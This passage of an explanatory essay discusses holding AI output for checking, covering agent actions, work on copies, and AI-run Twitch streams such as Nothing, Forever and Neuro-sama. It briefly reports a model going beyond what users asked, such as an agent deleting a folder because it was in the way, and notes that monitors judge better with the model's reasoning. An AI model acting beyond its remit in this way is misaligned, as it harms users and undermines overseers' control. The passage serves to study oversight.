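Holding an action delays everything that depends on it. SentGuard can check one chunk of text while the model writes the next, but an agent that has asked for the price of a flight can't decide whether to book until the price comes back. Designers can avoid some of these waits by letting the agent work on copies. It could reorganise a copy of the user's files, or write 40 emails and leave them as drafts, and a checker could inspect the whole job before anything took effect, as with a recorded release. Working on copies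 doesn't help with a negotiation, where the agent needs the other side's reply before its next step.

The checker may also need to know the agent's reason for acting. The UK AI Security Institute found that monitors given only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less reliable than those given its reasoning. This matters because OpenAI found the model more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for, though it still did so rarely. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the user wanted the folder gone or the agent is deleting it because it was in the way, and a longer delay would not help the checker tell which is true.

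### Live streams with an AI performer

A live stream run by AI again has an audience separate from the conversation. *Nothing, Forever*, an animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began streaming day and night on Twitch in December 2022. A language model wrote the dialogue, synthetic voices performed it, and viewers could influence the story through the chat. In February 2023 Twitch suspended the show for 14 days after its main character made transphobic and homophobic jokes in a stand-up routine.

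Viewers would have lost very little if each script had been held for a check, but the show's makers thought they already had one. The Decoder reported that they had switched to a less capable OpenAI model during an outage, and that co-creator Skyler Hartle said they believed OpenAI's moderation system had solved the problem. According to Gizmodo, the developers told users that they had mistakenly never used that system. Without a working check, a delay would only have postponed the same jokes by a few seconds.

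Neuro-sama, an animated character powered by a language model, interacts with her audience much more. She answers chat messages, sings, plays games and talks with human guests. Twitch banned her channel for two weeks in January 2023. Her creator, a British programmer known as Vedal, said Twitch gave no specific reason, but many people blamed her offensive remarks, which included Holocaust denial. Such bans give streamers much the same reason to use a delay as fines give radio stations. Vedal strengthened her filters, and she now says "filtered" in place of a forbidden remark, like a bleep.

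An eight-second broadcast delay would suit this kind of show fairly well. Neuro-sama and a guest could hear each other immediately, like a radio host and caller, while the public stream ran eight seconds late. One operator could protect everyone watching. Neuro-sama's Twitch audience has peaked at more than 45,000, and with that many viewers, a three-hour shift is about a quarter of a second of work per viewer. *Nothing, Forever* would need more than four full-time operators to cover the whole week, but by April 2026 it averaged only eight or nine viewers.

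With the delay, viewers who write in the chat would wait an extra eight seconds for a reply, and their reactions to a joke would arrive after the character had moved on. The show would not stall, because she could answer other people in the meantime.

For some fans, however, taking part is the main appeal. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 Neuro-sama fans, interviewed 12 and studied live chat logs. Her unpredictable exchanges with viewers attracted fans, who often paid to influence the stream, for example by sending a highlighted message with a new question. A false alarm could remove an answer that someone had paid for. Ye and colleagues recruited largely through fan groups, so their results describe keen fans better than casual viewers. Even so, eight of the 12 people they interviewed mainly watched clips, and an eight-second delay would make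 no difference to them.
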